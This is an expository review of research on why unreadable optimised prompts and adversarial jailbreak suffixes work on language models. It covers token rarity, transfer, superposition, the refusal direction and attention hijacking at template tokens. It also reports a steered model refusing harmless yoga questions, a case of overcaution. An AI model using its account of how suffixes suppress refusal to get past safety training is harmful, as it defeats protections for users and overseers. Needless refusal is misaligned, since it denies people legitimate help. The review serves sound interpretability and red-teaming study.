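The film-critic prompt stopped working without "embry", a fragment with no obvious connection to films or critics. The fragment isn't an ordinary keyword, and nothing suggests that it carries hidden content. The third explanation is that it works because models behave erratically on input unlike their training data.

Training corrects a model's predictions only on the text in its training set. After a string that isn't in that set, such as "pulls Ryan critics embry", the model still gives every token some probability of coming next, but those probabilities are side effects of adjustments made for other text. There are so many possible strings that, for any given sentence, some will probably happen to make the model favour it, and a search like GCG can find one of them.

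If unreadable prompts exploit flaws, the flaws must come from training, because untrained networks don't have them. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) ran AutoPrompt on three copies of a language model with random weights, using the settings that had produced good prompts for the trained model. The resulting prompts scored 0% in nearly every case.

### Rare tokens

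Melamed, McCabe and Huang had the training text for two models, Pythia-1.4B and the small story model with the whole-word tokeniser. They compared the tokens in optimised prompts with this text and found that, for both models, the optimised prompts relied on rarer tokens than the natural prompts they imitated.

They also measured how evenly each set of prompts spread its use over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of all uses that go to token $i$, and there are $N$ different tokens, the normalised entropy is

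$$H=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

The score is 1 when every token is equally common. If one of four tokens accounts for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each, the score is about 0.68. Ordinary language is uneven in this way because words like "the" are so frequent. For Pythia, natural prompts scored 0.80 and optimised ones 0.93; for the story model, they scored 0.71 and 0.90.

Rare tokens could be a weakness because a model's training data contains few examples of them. Developers fix a tokeniser's vocabulary before they train the model, and may build it from different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text but almost absent from the model's training text gets its own token, but training hardly ever adjusts that token's embedding. Researchers call these under-trained tokens *glitch tokens* when they make models behave strangely. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp",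 which Rumbelow and Watkins described in 2023.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang tentatively suggest that under-trained tokens give the search a stronger signal. This is plausible because the estimated benefit of a swap depends on the difference between two embeddings, so a token with an unusual embedding can get an extreme estimate. But the search keeps such a token only if it actually lowers the loss.

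Another, simpler explanation for the tokens' rarity is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones. Drawing tokens uniformly at random would give a normalised entropy close to 1, and the entropy of Pythia's optimised prompts is about two thirds of the way from that of natural prompts to this value.

The high entropy counts against glitch tokens as the main cause. If a few dozen of them caused most of the effect, they would recur across prompts and the entropy would be low. Every word in the story model's vocabulary comes from the stories it was trained on, yet the search still found garbled twins for that model. Barring unusual tokens also made little difference in the earlier evil-twins study. Glitch tokens may explain some strings, but optimised prompts seem to work without them.

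### Different activations

Kervadec and colleagues looked inside two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, while the models completed facts such as which continent a place belongs to. One of the best strings that AutoPrompt's search found for the continent question put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place. On OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt strings averaged 46.1% accuracy and human-written prompts averaged 28.8%, even though the strings had about 75 times higher perplexity. AutoPrompt had the advantage of learning from about 1,000 examples of each kind of fact.

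The researchers then recorded which internal units each prompt activated. They chose units that earlier work had compared to memory slots because each one responds to certain patterns in the text and makes certain next tokens more likely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

Pairs of human-written prompts that activated more of the same units also tended to produce more of the same answers (a correlation of 0.60 on OPT-1.3b). The correlation was similar for pairs of AutoPrompt strings (0.61), but it was only 0.13 when a human-written prompt was paired with an AutoPrompt string. The two types of prompt could lead to the same answer while activating largely different units.

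Kervadec and colleagues also checked which words activate the units typical of each type of prompt. For human prompts, these were mostly ordinary words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". For AutoPrompt strings on OPT-350m, many were programming terms such as "handler", "iterator" and "filename". They suggest that only natural prompts use a linguistic circuit, and that unnatural prompts use a route that arose as a side effect of training.

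That suggestion goes beyond the evidence, because the profile of AutoPrompt strings comes from only four units in each model. On OPT-1.3b, those units also responded to many ordinary words, including "early", "monitor" and "complex". The overlap between human and machine-made prompts also tended to be higher in the larger model. The difference between the two kinds of prompt may be smaller still in the much larger models people now use, though two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

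Melamed, McCabe and Huang took the question to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron in a layer, they compared its average activation on natural and optimised prompts:

$$\Delta_j=\text{mean}_{\text{natural}}(h_j)-\text{mean}_{\text{optimised}}(h_j)$$

They then trained a simple classifier on the neurons with the largest differences. It distinguished the two types of prompt with high accuracy, even when it used very few neurons. In a control test, similar classifiers did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from random ones. The control result is puzzling because a random string is at least as strange as an optimised one, so the neurons can't simply be measuring how strange the input is.

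A difference in activations doesn't show that natural and optimised prompts work by different mechanisms. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on natural prompts and 0.9 on optimised ones. A classifier could separate the prompts using that neuron alone, even if the neuron has no effect on the answer. English and French versions of the same question would also produce different activations, but the model might use the same stored fact to answer both.

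To test whether the separating neurons matter, Melamed, McCabe and Huang set them to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. For both optimised and natural prompts, these tokens changed much more than when the researchers zeroed random neurons, and in most layers the effect on the two types was about equal. The neurons therefore appear to matter for both. If optimised prompts depended on a pathway of their own, zeroing these neurons should have left the predictions for natural prompts mostly intact.

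This contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that optimised prompts would be more sensitive. The neurons that distinguish the two types seem to be part of machinery that both types use, but with different levels of activation. Still, setting a neuron to zero can put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and this general damage might hurt both types equally. A better test would set each neuron to its usual value on natural prompts. If the optimised prompt still worked, its unusual activations would be a by-product.

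Melamed, McCabe and Huang converted the activations at each layer into predictions. In the chat models, the predictions for a natural prompt and its unreadable twin started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. This pattern is compatible with the unreadable prompt reaching the answer by a separate route, but also with the model gradually interpreting an unusual input.

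### Small edits

Optimised prompts often stop working after a small change, whereas a message should usually survive a typing error. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made four chat models produce a chosen sentence word for word. Their 800 targets came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic texts. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%.

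Removing the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts for the LLaMA2 models. Much of this effect may come from changing several tokens at once, since these prompts usually contain several punctuation marks and changing any two tokens broke 90% of them.

Natural prompts can also depend on punctuation. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that removing the full stop from "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." shifted the story model's behaviour by 17.8 on the Kullback–Leibler measure. Removing the exclamation mark from the prompt's garbled twin shifted it by 14.0. In both prompts, removing any other token had a much smaller effect. This fits Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests, in which the last token was important.

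Cherepanova and Zou also count a prompt as a failure if the model changes even one word of the target. One target described "Moskva" as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Its prompt failed because Vicuna-7B described "Moskva" as the second album by a Russian post-hardcore band. An edited prompt could fail in the same way and still convey the topic.

Even for exact wording, a prompt's fragility mostly shows that it has no redundant tokens. A telephone number also stops working when one digit changes. English sentences contain many redundant words, but nothing in a search that fits all 20 tokens together favors redundancy. Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened Wikipedia prompts until removing any remaining token would change the continuation. The resulting prompts are fragile by construction, but that is no reason to conclude that these remnants of ordinary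 text exploit a flaw.

When Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make a model produce a given text, they succeeded for 66% of Wikipedia sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B, but for fewer than 3% of random token strings. If strange input simply made models erratic, the searches should have been able to produce almost any output. The prompts evidently depend on the model's ability to continue a plausible sentence once it has started. Prompts for Wikipedia targets also often contain fragments such as "wiki" or "ipedia", which look more like hints about the source than accidents, since they never appear in the targets themselves.

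Two other results fit the flaw explanation better. With LLaMA2-7B, successful gibberish prompts made the Wikipedia sentences more probable than an explicit instruction to repeat them did, with a typical probability per token of about 55% against 15%. This may be partly because chat models often start with a few words of their own before repeating anything. With Vicuna-7B, the instruction worked better (91% against 77%).

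The second result is that the models produced toxic target texts more often than Wikipedia ones, although safety training should make toxic text harder to produce. Vicuna-7B produced 81% of the toxic targets and 66% of the Wikipedia ones, while LLaMA2-7B produced 55% and 40%. The toxic texts were also among the easiest for the models to predict, which could account for the higher rates, but there is no sign that safety training made them harder to get. Cherepanova and Zou take this to mean that the models' training on human preferences doesn't extend to input far from ordinary language.

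They found something similar with a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Gibberish prompts still got it to produce 36% of a set of sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model. The training made gibberish prompts less effective, but not nearly enough to show that the model had forgotten the books. These results are the study's best evidence for a flaw because they show learned behaviour failing on unusual input, whereas a string that stops working when altered only shows that it was finely tuned.

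### Strings that identify one model

If a string carries content that models in general can use, it should work on more than one model. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) made strings that work on only one model, and used them to check which model an application uses.

One method for identifying a model starts with a request to write a random string of, say, four digits. It then uses GCG to find a suffix that makes one particular model answer with a number chosen in advance. Any other model should give a different number, so an auditor could send the prompt to an unknown application to test whether it uses that model.

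Llama-2-7B-chat gave the chosen four-digit number 95.2% of the time, Vicuna-7B 97.0% and Guanaco-7B 100%. Other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. Suffixes that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 13-billion-parameter version, even though the two had the same training data.

GCG produced such specific strings only after its search was restricted. When the target was 314, the first suffixes contained "314", "thirty-one", the Roman numeral "XIV" or the French "quatorze" (fourteen). Hints like these might work on any capable model. Gubri and colleagues therefore barred digits from the search, along with 445 words related to numbers, including number words in six languages, days of the week and geometric terms. The table gives the percentage of replies in which other models produced the chosen four-digit number.

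| Barred from the search | Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-chat | Suffixes found on Guanaco-7B | Suffixes found on Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.82 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Only digits | 1.35 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| Digits and related words | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A search that barred only digits produced a suffix containing "forty sevenones Those XIII digits". The researchers had optimised it on Llama-2-7B-chat for the number 4713, and Guanaco-13B consistently gave 4713 too. The hint is easy to see once you know the answer, because "forty seven" is followed by XIII, the Roman numeral for 13.

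This experiment partly supports both sides. The search used readable hints when it could, and these caused some transfer. Without them, it still found strings that worked on their own model almost every time. Those strings must depend on quirks of that model, or at least on something that other models don't share. They are the closest counterpart in text to Nakkiran's pure bugs for image classifiers.

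Transfer was rare even without restrictions, at under 4%. But a four-digit number is an unusual target. No topic suggests 4713 in the way that a few words can suggest a film review, so a string either spells the number out or relies on a quirk of the model. Gubri and colleagues also ran the search for 1,500 rounds, and longer searches tend to fit a string more closely to its own model. Their results show that model-specific strings exist and are easy to find, but not how often ordinary optimised prompts are model-specific.

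### Suffixes that fail to transfer

Researchers have also disagreed about how well adversarial suffixes transfer. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reported that a nonsense string optimised to cause errors can sometimes transfer easily between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent.

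The models' vulnerability depended heavily on how developers had made them safe. Models trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to attack, even with a suffix optimised directly on them. Models that had only been fine-tuned on examples of good replies refused many unsafe requests in normal use but were highly susceptible to suffixes. Most suffixes found on these models also worked on new unsafe instructions from five different domains.

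The failures in this study are weaker evidence about the suffixes' content than they might seem. If a suffix optimised directly on a model usually fails, we can't expect a suffix optimised on another model to succeed, whatever it contains. The target model may process the suffix just as the original model did and still refuse because its tendency to refuse is stronger. Transfer between two models that are both vulnerable to direct attack is a fairer test.

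### What transfer can prove

A string that works on two models depends on something the models share. That could be knowledge of a language, in which case the string may well carry content. But models also share other things, and a string could exploit any of them.

| What both models have | How a string could transfer without usable content | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The same tokeniser | Both receive the same odd tokens, including any under-trained ones | Try a model with a different tokeniser |
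| Overlapping training text | Both have learned the same accidental associations from it | Try a model trained on separately collected text |
| A family connection | Both started from the same base model, or one learned from the other's replies | Try a model with no such connection |

Kervadec and colleagues suggest a second possibility, that machine-made prompts may transfer between models because most language models have the same general design and learn partly from the same web pages. This is hard to rule out because few capable models have been trained on text with no such overlap.

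Models are also related more often than their names suggest. When Gubri and colleagues asked OpenChat 3.5 what it was, it answered that it was OpenAI's GPT-4. They attribute such mistakes to training on another model's replies, which may also pass on some of that model's other behaviors.

The tokeniser explanation is easier to test. Duan and colleagues' unnatural strings also helped models with different tokenisers from the two models used in the search, so identical tokens can't fully explain the transfer. Identical tokens also don't guarantee transfer, as the two Llama-2 models show.

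Transfer to a new task on a new model is better evidence that a string carries content than transfer of the original output. A string that makes one fixed sentence probable could rely on a quirk that the two models share. It is much harder to see how a quirk would let the new model correctly answer a question about that sentence when the search didn't use the question. Duan and colleagues' question tests measure this kind of transfer, while most tests of adversarial suffixes only check whether the model complies.

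### Interference between features

One possible source of the flaw is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little trouble as long as only a few features are active at once, but an unusual input can activate a harmful combination.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let the first have a direction of length 1 pointing straight to the right, the second one at 60 degrees above it, and the third one at 60 degrees below it:

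$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features are active at levels $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the network's internal state is $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. To find out how active feature $j$ is, a later layer projects this state onto its direction:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the true level, and the sum is interference from the other features. Here $v_1\cdot v_2$ and $v_1\cdot v_3$ are both 0.5, while $v_2\cdot v_3$ is −0.5. Suppose the network ignores any reading below 0.3.

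| Features present, each at 0.4 | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 | Features detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, the threshold removes the interference. When features 2 and 3 occur together, the network detects feature 1, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. The last row is identical to the first because $v_2+v_3=v_1$, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. If features 2 and 3 almost never occur together in the training data, the network loses very little by storing them this way.

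Real networks have many more dimensions and smaller overlaps, but many features can interfere at once. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each at only 0.05 adds $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$ to the target's reading.

### Tests on toy models and images

Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, so they could control the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. The networks generally became more vulnerable to small adversarial changes as superposition increased, though vulnerability dipped when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

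Training networks on adversarial examples to make them robust reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about half that of ordinary networks. So in the toy setting, superposition affected robustness, and training for robustness also affected superposition.

The evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody can count the true features of ResNet18, an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on it, which are separate networks that reconstruct activations from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust classifier ignores fine detail and so has simpler activations, regardless of how much its features overlap. In another test, adversarial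 images from a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as normal images did, which would be expected if attacks work by adding up many small effects.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried to predict the attacks themselves. In their artificial task, each class has its own inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The correct class can be recalculated after any change to the input, so the researchers could tell whether a change had caused a real mistake or had altered the right answer.

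For this network, they could work out the most effective attack. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the current and target classes, the best small change is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

An attack should therefore also change inputs from other classes, to the extent that their directions overlap with the difference between these two. A standard gradient method found attacks that pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the classes no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

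Overlaps between features also explain why an attack can transfer between networks even if it contains nothing useful. The researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, attacks on one network worked on a second network 5% of the time. When inputs were active in pairs, the figure was 33%, and when a pattern linked all the classes, it was 98%. Stronger patterns in the data leave fewer good ways to arrange the features, so separately trained networks end up with the same overlaps and make the same mistakes.

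A string that works on several language models doesn't necessarily carry useful content. If models trained on similar text arrange their features similarly, the string could work on several of them because of a shared flaw. But the feature it activates can still be real and useful. In the example with three features, feature 1 keeps its usual meaning, and only the evidence for it is false. Gorton and Lewis use this point to explain the mislabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that adversarial images activate combinations of useful circuits, so a new classifier can learn something true from them.

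Image classifiers gave more mixed results. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and added a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made one model classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but normal accuracy fell to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16.

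Interference could also matter in networks without a deliberately narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common training method that keeps a network's weights small, made the networks use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Neither paper tests optimised prompts, so applying their results to token strings is an inference, though a reasonable one in some ways. Llama 3 8B, for example, has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its main internal state, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. A jumble of code, names and foreign words might also activate combinations of features that ordinary text never does. But an image attack can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, while a prompt search has to choose whole tokens, each with a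 large effect, so the search may not have enough control to add up many small overlaps precisely.

A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations could help settle this. Researchers could check which features are active just before the model starts its sentence in response to a prompt like the film critic's. If "embry" matters because of interference, it should activate many weak, unrelated features that together push the model towards a film review, and removing any one of them should make little difference. If it matters as a hint, one or two relevant features should account for most of its effect.

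## What adversarial suffixes do inside a model

The internal effects of adversarial suffixes are easier to study than those of prompts like the film critic's, because the model either refuses or complies, and researchers know of a direction in chat models' activations that strongly affects which it does. They can therefore measure how a suffix changes the activations along that direction before the model begins its reply.

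### The refusal direction

The software around a chat model adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. These *template tokens* are the last thing the model processes before it answers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens. They then subtracted one average from the other:

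$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in\text{harmful}}x(t)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\in\text{harmless}}x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the activation vector after instruction $t$, at one layer and one template token, and $n$ and $m$ are both 128. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the averages were $(3,1)$ for harmful instructions and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(2,0)$, because whatever the second number represents is common to both kinds of instruction and cancels.

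Every combination of layer and template token gives a candidate direction. For each model, the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best and changed other behaviour least. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These results show that the direction affects refusal rather than only correlating with it.

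It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

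To test this, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions about whether they could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but don't fully reverse the model's internal classification of the request as harmful.

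Jailbreaks differ in how they affect refusal and harmfulness inside a model. *HARC* (2026) describes one attack that suppressed refusal and left harmfulness intact, another that lowered harmfulness while refusal rose, and a third that suppressed both. Findings about unreadable suffixes may therefore not apply to other attacks.

Refusal also does not always depend on a single direction. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites later work that found several independent refusal directions, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to have more than one. A suffix that weakens the direction found by subtracting averages may leave others in place.

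### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last template token, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the refusal direction.

The alignment was strong for the harmful instructions and stayed strong with random tokens. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The random-token control shows that gibberish in general doesn't have this effect.

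The researchers also looked at attention, the part of a model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of information from them. These weights add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to the suffix must give less to other tokens.

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Much of these heads' attention normally went to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, and they contributed much less to refusal.

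The measurements show that these heads stopped picking up the harmful words and that the model refused less, but not that the first change caused the second, though that is a natural interpretation. They also come from one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The researchers chose a suffix that worked on many requests, so it may not be typical even for that model.

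### The same drop with many suffixes

The drop in refusal, at least, is common. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied 10,000 suffixes on each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They paired each suffix with requests it had not been made for, giving 990,000 pairs per model. For each pair, they measured how far the suffix lowered the activations along the refusal direction and how far it moved them in all other directions.

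The table shows how much the odds of a successful attack rise when each measure, taken alone, goes up by one standard deviation. The multipliers follow from the study's regression coefficients.

| Model | Larger drop along the refusal direction | Larger movement in other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 13 times | 4.2 times |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 times | 1.1 times |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 times | 13 times |
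| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 times | 2.9 times |

In a combined analysis of the measures, a larger drop along the refusal direction still correlated with more success on all four models. Larger movement in other directions correlated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

In the same study, a suffix made for one request worked only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning than on other requests. An effect this small counts against one version of the content explanation, in which a suffix carries information about the particular request it was made for. If suffixes carry content, it is more likely to be something general, such as an instruction to comply.

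The strong link between the refusal direction and attack success is less informative than it looks, because a model's first word depends directly on the activations at the last template token. A model that is about to comply should show little refusal there, whatever made it comply. An explanation of how suffixes work has to cover what happens earlier.

### Where the suffix acts

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) is the most detailed study of this. It used about 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters. The suffixes came from 300 searches, each aimed at a single harmful instruction. Many of the suffixes are closely related because the researchers kept several strings from different stages of a search.

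The researchers tried the suffixes on 741 harmful instructions, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts, and used a classifier to score the replies. They call the share of instructions on which a suffix succeeds its *universality*. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20–60%, even though the search for each suffix had used only one instruction.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they ran only some of their tests on these models. They used only Gemma2-2B in the experiments that locate the suffix's effect.

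A suffix can influence the reply in two ways. The template tokens can take in information from the suffix and pass it on, or the reply tokens can attend to the suffix directly. *Attention knockout* blocks one of these routes by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer. The researchers applied it to 1,000 successful attacks and counted how many then failed.

Closing the route from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while closing other routes only occasionally did. This may be because the model could no longer begin its reply with a word of agreement, which strongly affects what follows. But when the researchers supplied such a word themselves, nearly all the attacks still failed. Even when they supplied a whole opening phrase of agreement, closing the route stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. The suffix must therefore do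 more than produce an agreeable first word.

Like setting neurons to zero, knockout can make an attack fail just by damaging the model's processing. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, gives an example from a different attack, in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Overwriting the activations at that point with ones from harmful requests made the model refuse every time, but so did using activations from harmless requests, so the disruption itself was enough. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiment, closing other routes had only a small effect, which is some evidence that such damage doesn't explain their result.

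Their second test is more convincing because it tries to turn a refusal into a detailed harmful answer, which random damage would rarely do. The test uses *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers formed 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same harmful instruction, but one had a suffix that had failed and the other had a suffix that had succeeded. They ran the failed prompt again, but at the template tokens they replaced the output of the attention layers with the output from the successful run. In most cases, the attack now worked. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply made the attack succeed slightly more often.

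The template tokens are also a plausible place for a suffix to act. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal forms there, and that models refused fewer harmful instructions when those tokens were absent. For Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

However, patching doesn't show what the suffix does at these tokens, because the copied output includes everything that attention brought in from the prompt. In the successful run, the suffix may have added something that favours compliance, the request may have contributed less than usual, or both.

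### Measuring dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured how much each part of the prompt contributed. In any layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of vectors, one from each token so far. Call the vector from token $i$, added up over all heads, $y_i$, and the total $Y$. The *dominance score* of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}y_i\right)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

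A group's score is the share of the total that comes from that group, measured along the total's direction. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. A group's score can be negative or greater than 1 if groups contribute in opposite directions.

Suppose a prompt has only two groups of tokens, the request and the suffix, and activations again have two dimensions, the first of which is the refusal direction. If the request contributes $(2,0)$ and the suffix $(0,4)$, the total is $(2,4)$, whose squared length is $4+16=20$. The suffix's score is $(0\times2+4\times4)/20=0.8$, and the request's is $(2\times2+0\times4)/20=0.2$. The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the request contributes $(2,0)$ when there is no suffix.

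| What happens | Request contributes | Suffix contributes | Total | Suffix's dominance | Total along refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix adds something unrelated to refusal | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 4) | 16/20 = 0.8 | 2 |
| Suffix pushes against refusal | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | 8/10 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Request contributes less than usual | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1 |

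The suffix is equally dominant in all three rows, but its effect on refusal differs, and so does the reason for that effect. Even in the first row, the suffix could make refusal less influential, because models rescale their activations between steps, so a large unrelated vector makes everything else relatively smaller.

### What the scores showed

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text placed after the same 30 harmful instructions: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, requests for a certain style, insistent demands for a harmless opening, and insistent demands to comply (a handwritten jailbreak).

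Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other texts, including the handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. The suffixes' dominance was also unusual compared with texts attached to harmless instructions.

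Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to have higher dominance scores. For 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of instructions and compared it with the suffix's universality. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The first and last layers showed no such link. On Qwen2.5, the correlation reached 0.62 for 100 suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't report this comparison for Llama-3.1.

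The correlation also appeared when the researchers calculated dominance only from attacks that the model had refused. Dominance in those attacks still predicted which suffixes worked elsewhere, so, unlike the refusal measurements, high dominance can't be just a sign that the model is about to comply.

Still, a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranking. The reported uncertainty range of 0.47 to 0.62 is probably too narrow, since suffixes from the same search aren't independent. The most universal suffixes typically seem to have high dominance, but high dominance doesn't guarantee that a suffix will work widely.

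### Do suffixes carry content?

The most recent evidence that suffixes carry content comes from somewhat larger models, with eight to nine billion parameters. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories illustrating a concept and its opposite, such as honesty and deception, for 1,036 pairs of concepts relevant to AI safety. They then subtracted average activations to get a direction for each pair, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal.

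Adding GCG suffixes changed the activations at the last template token, before the model began its reply. The activations moved towards concepts with labels such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing proxy objectives. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher.

These concepts may not be a translation of the suffix, because the shifts have other possible explanations. The researchers looked only for concepts relevant to safety, so the largest shifts were bound to have safety-related names. A model about to answer a harmful request might also have a high reading for "harmful-content generation" whatever caused it to answer. Scherbakov and colleagues themselves warn that a high reading can come from a related direction. The cipher result is more intriguing, but a model may also process a random string as cipher text,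 so the result needs to be compared with the effect of random suffixes.

The shifts along these directions help the attack succeed. When the researchers pushed activations the opposite way, the average harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.527 to 0.079, while pushes of the same size in random directions lowered it only to 0.377. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. These results don't show that the suffix conveys the named concepts, since strengthening refusal in some other way could have the same effect.

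The suffixes may also work through ordinary words left in them. A few words that suggest compliance could affect the template tokens by the same route as the unreadable tokens, and these experiments can't rule this out because they score dominance for the whole suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues' handwritten demands to comply are a partial test. If suffixes were just garbled versions of such demands, one might expect similar dominance, but the suffixes had much more. However, only the suffixes had been optimised, which could explain the difference. The comparison of evil twins with GPT-4's guesses has the same limitation.

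### Normal route or overload?

Some of the findings apply to ordinary prompts too. All prompts influence the reply partly through the template tokens, and text near the end of a prompt often has a strong effect, as the last token did in Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiments. Attention is the only part of these models that carries information between tokens, so any suffix has to act through it, whether the suffix gives a clear instruction or exploits a flaw.

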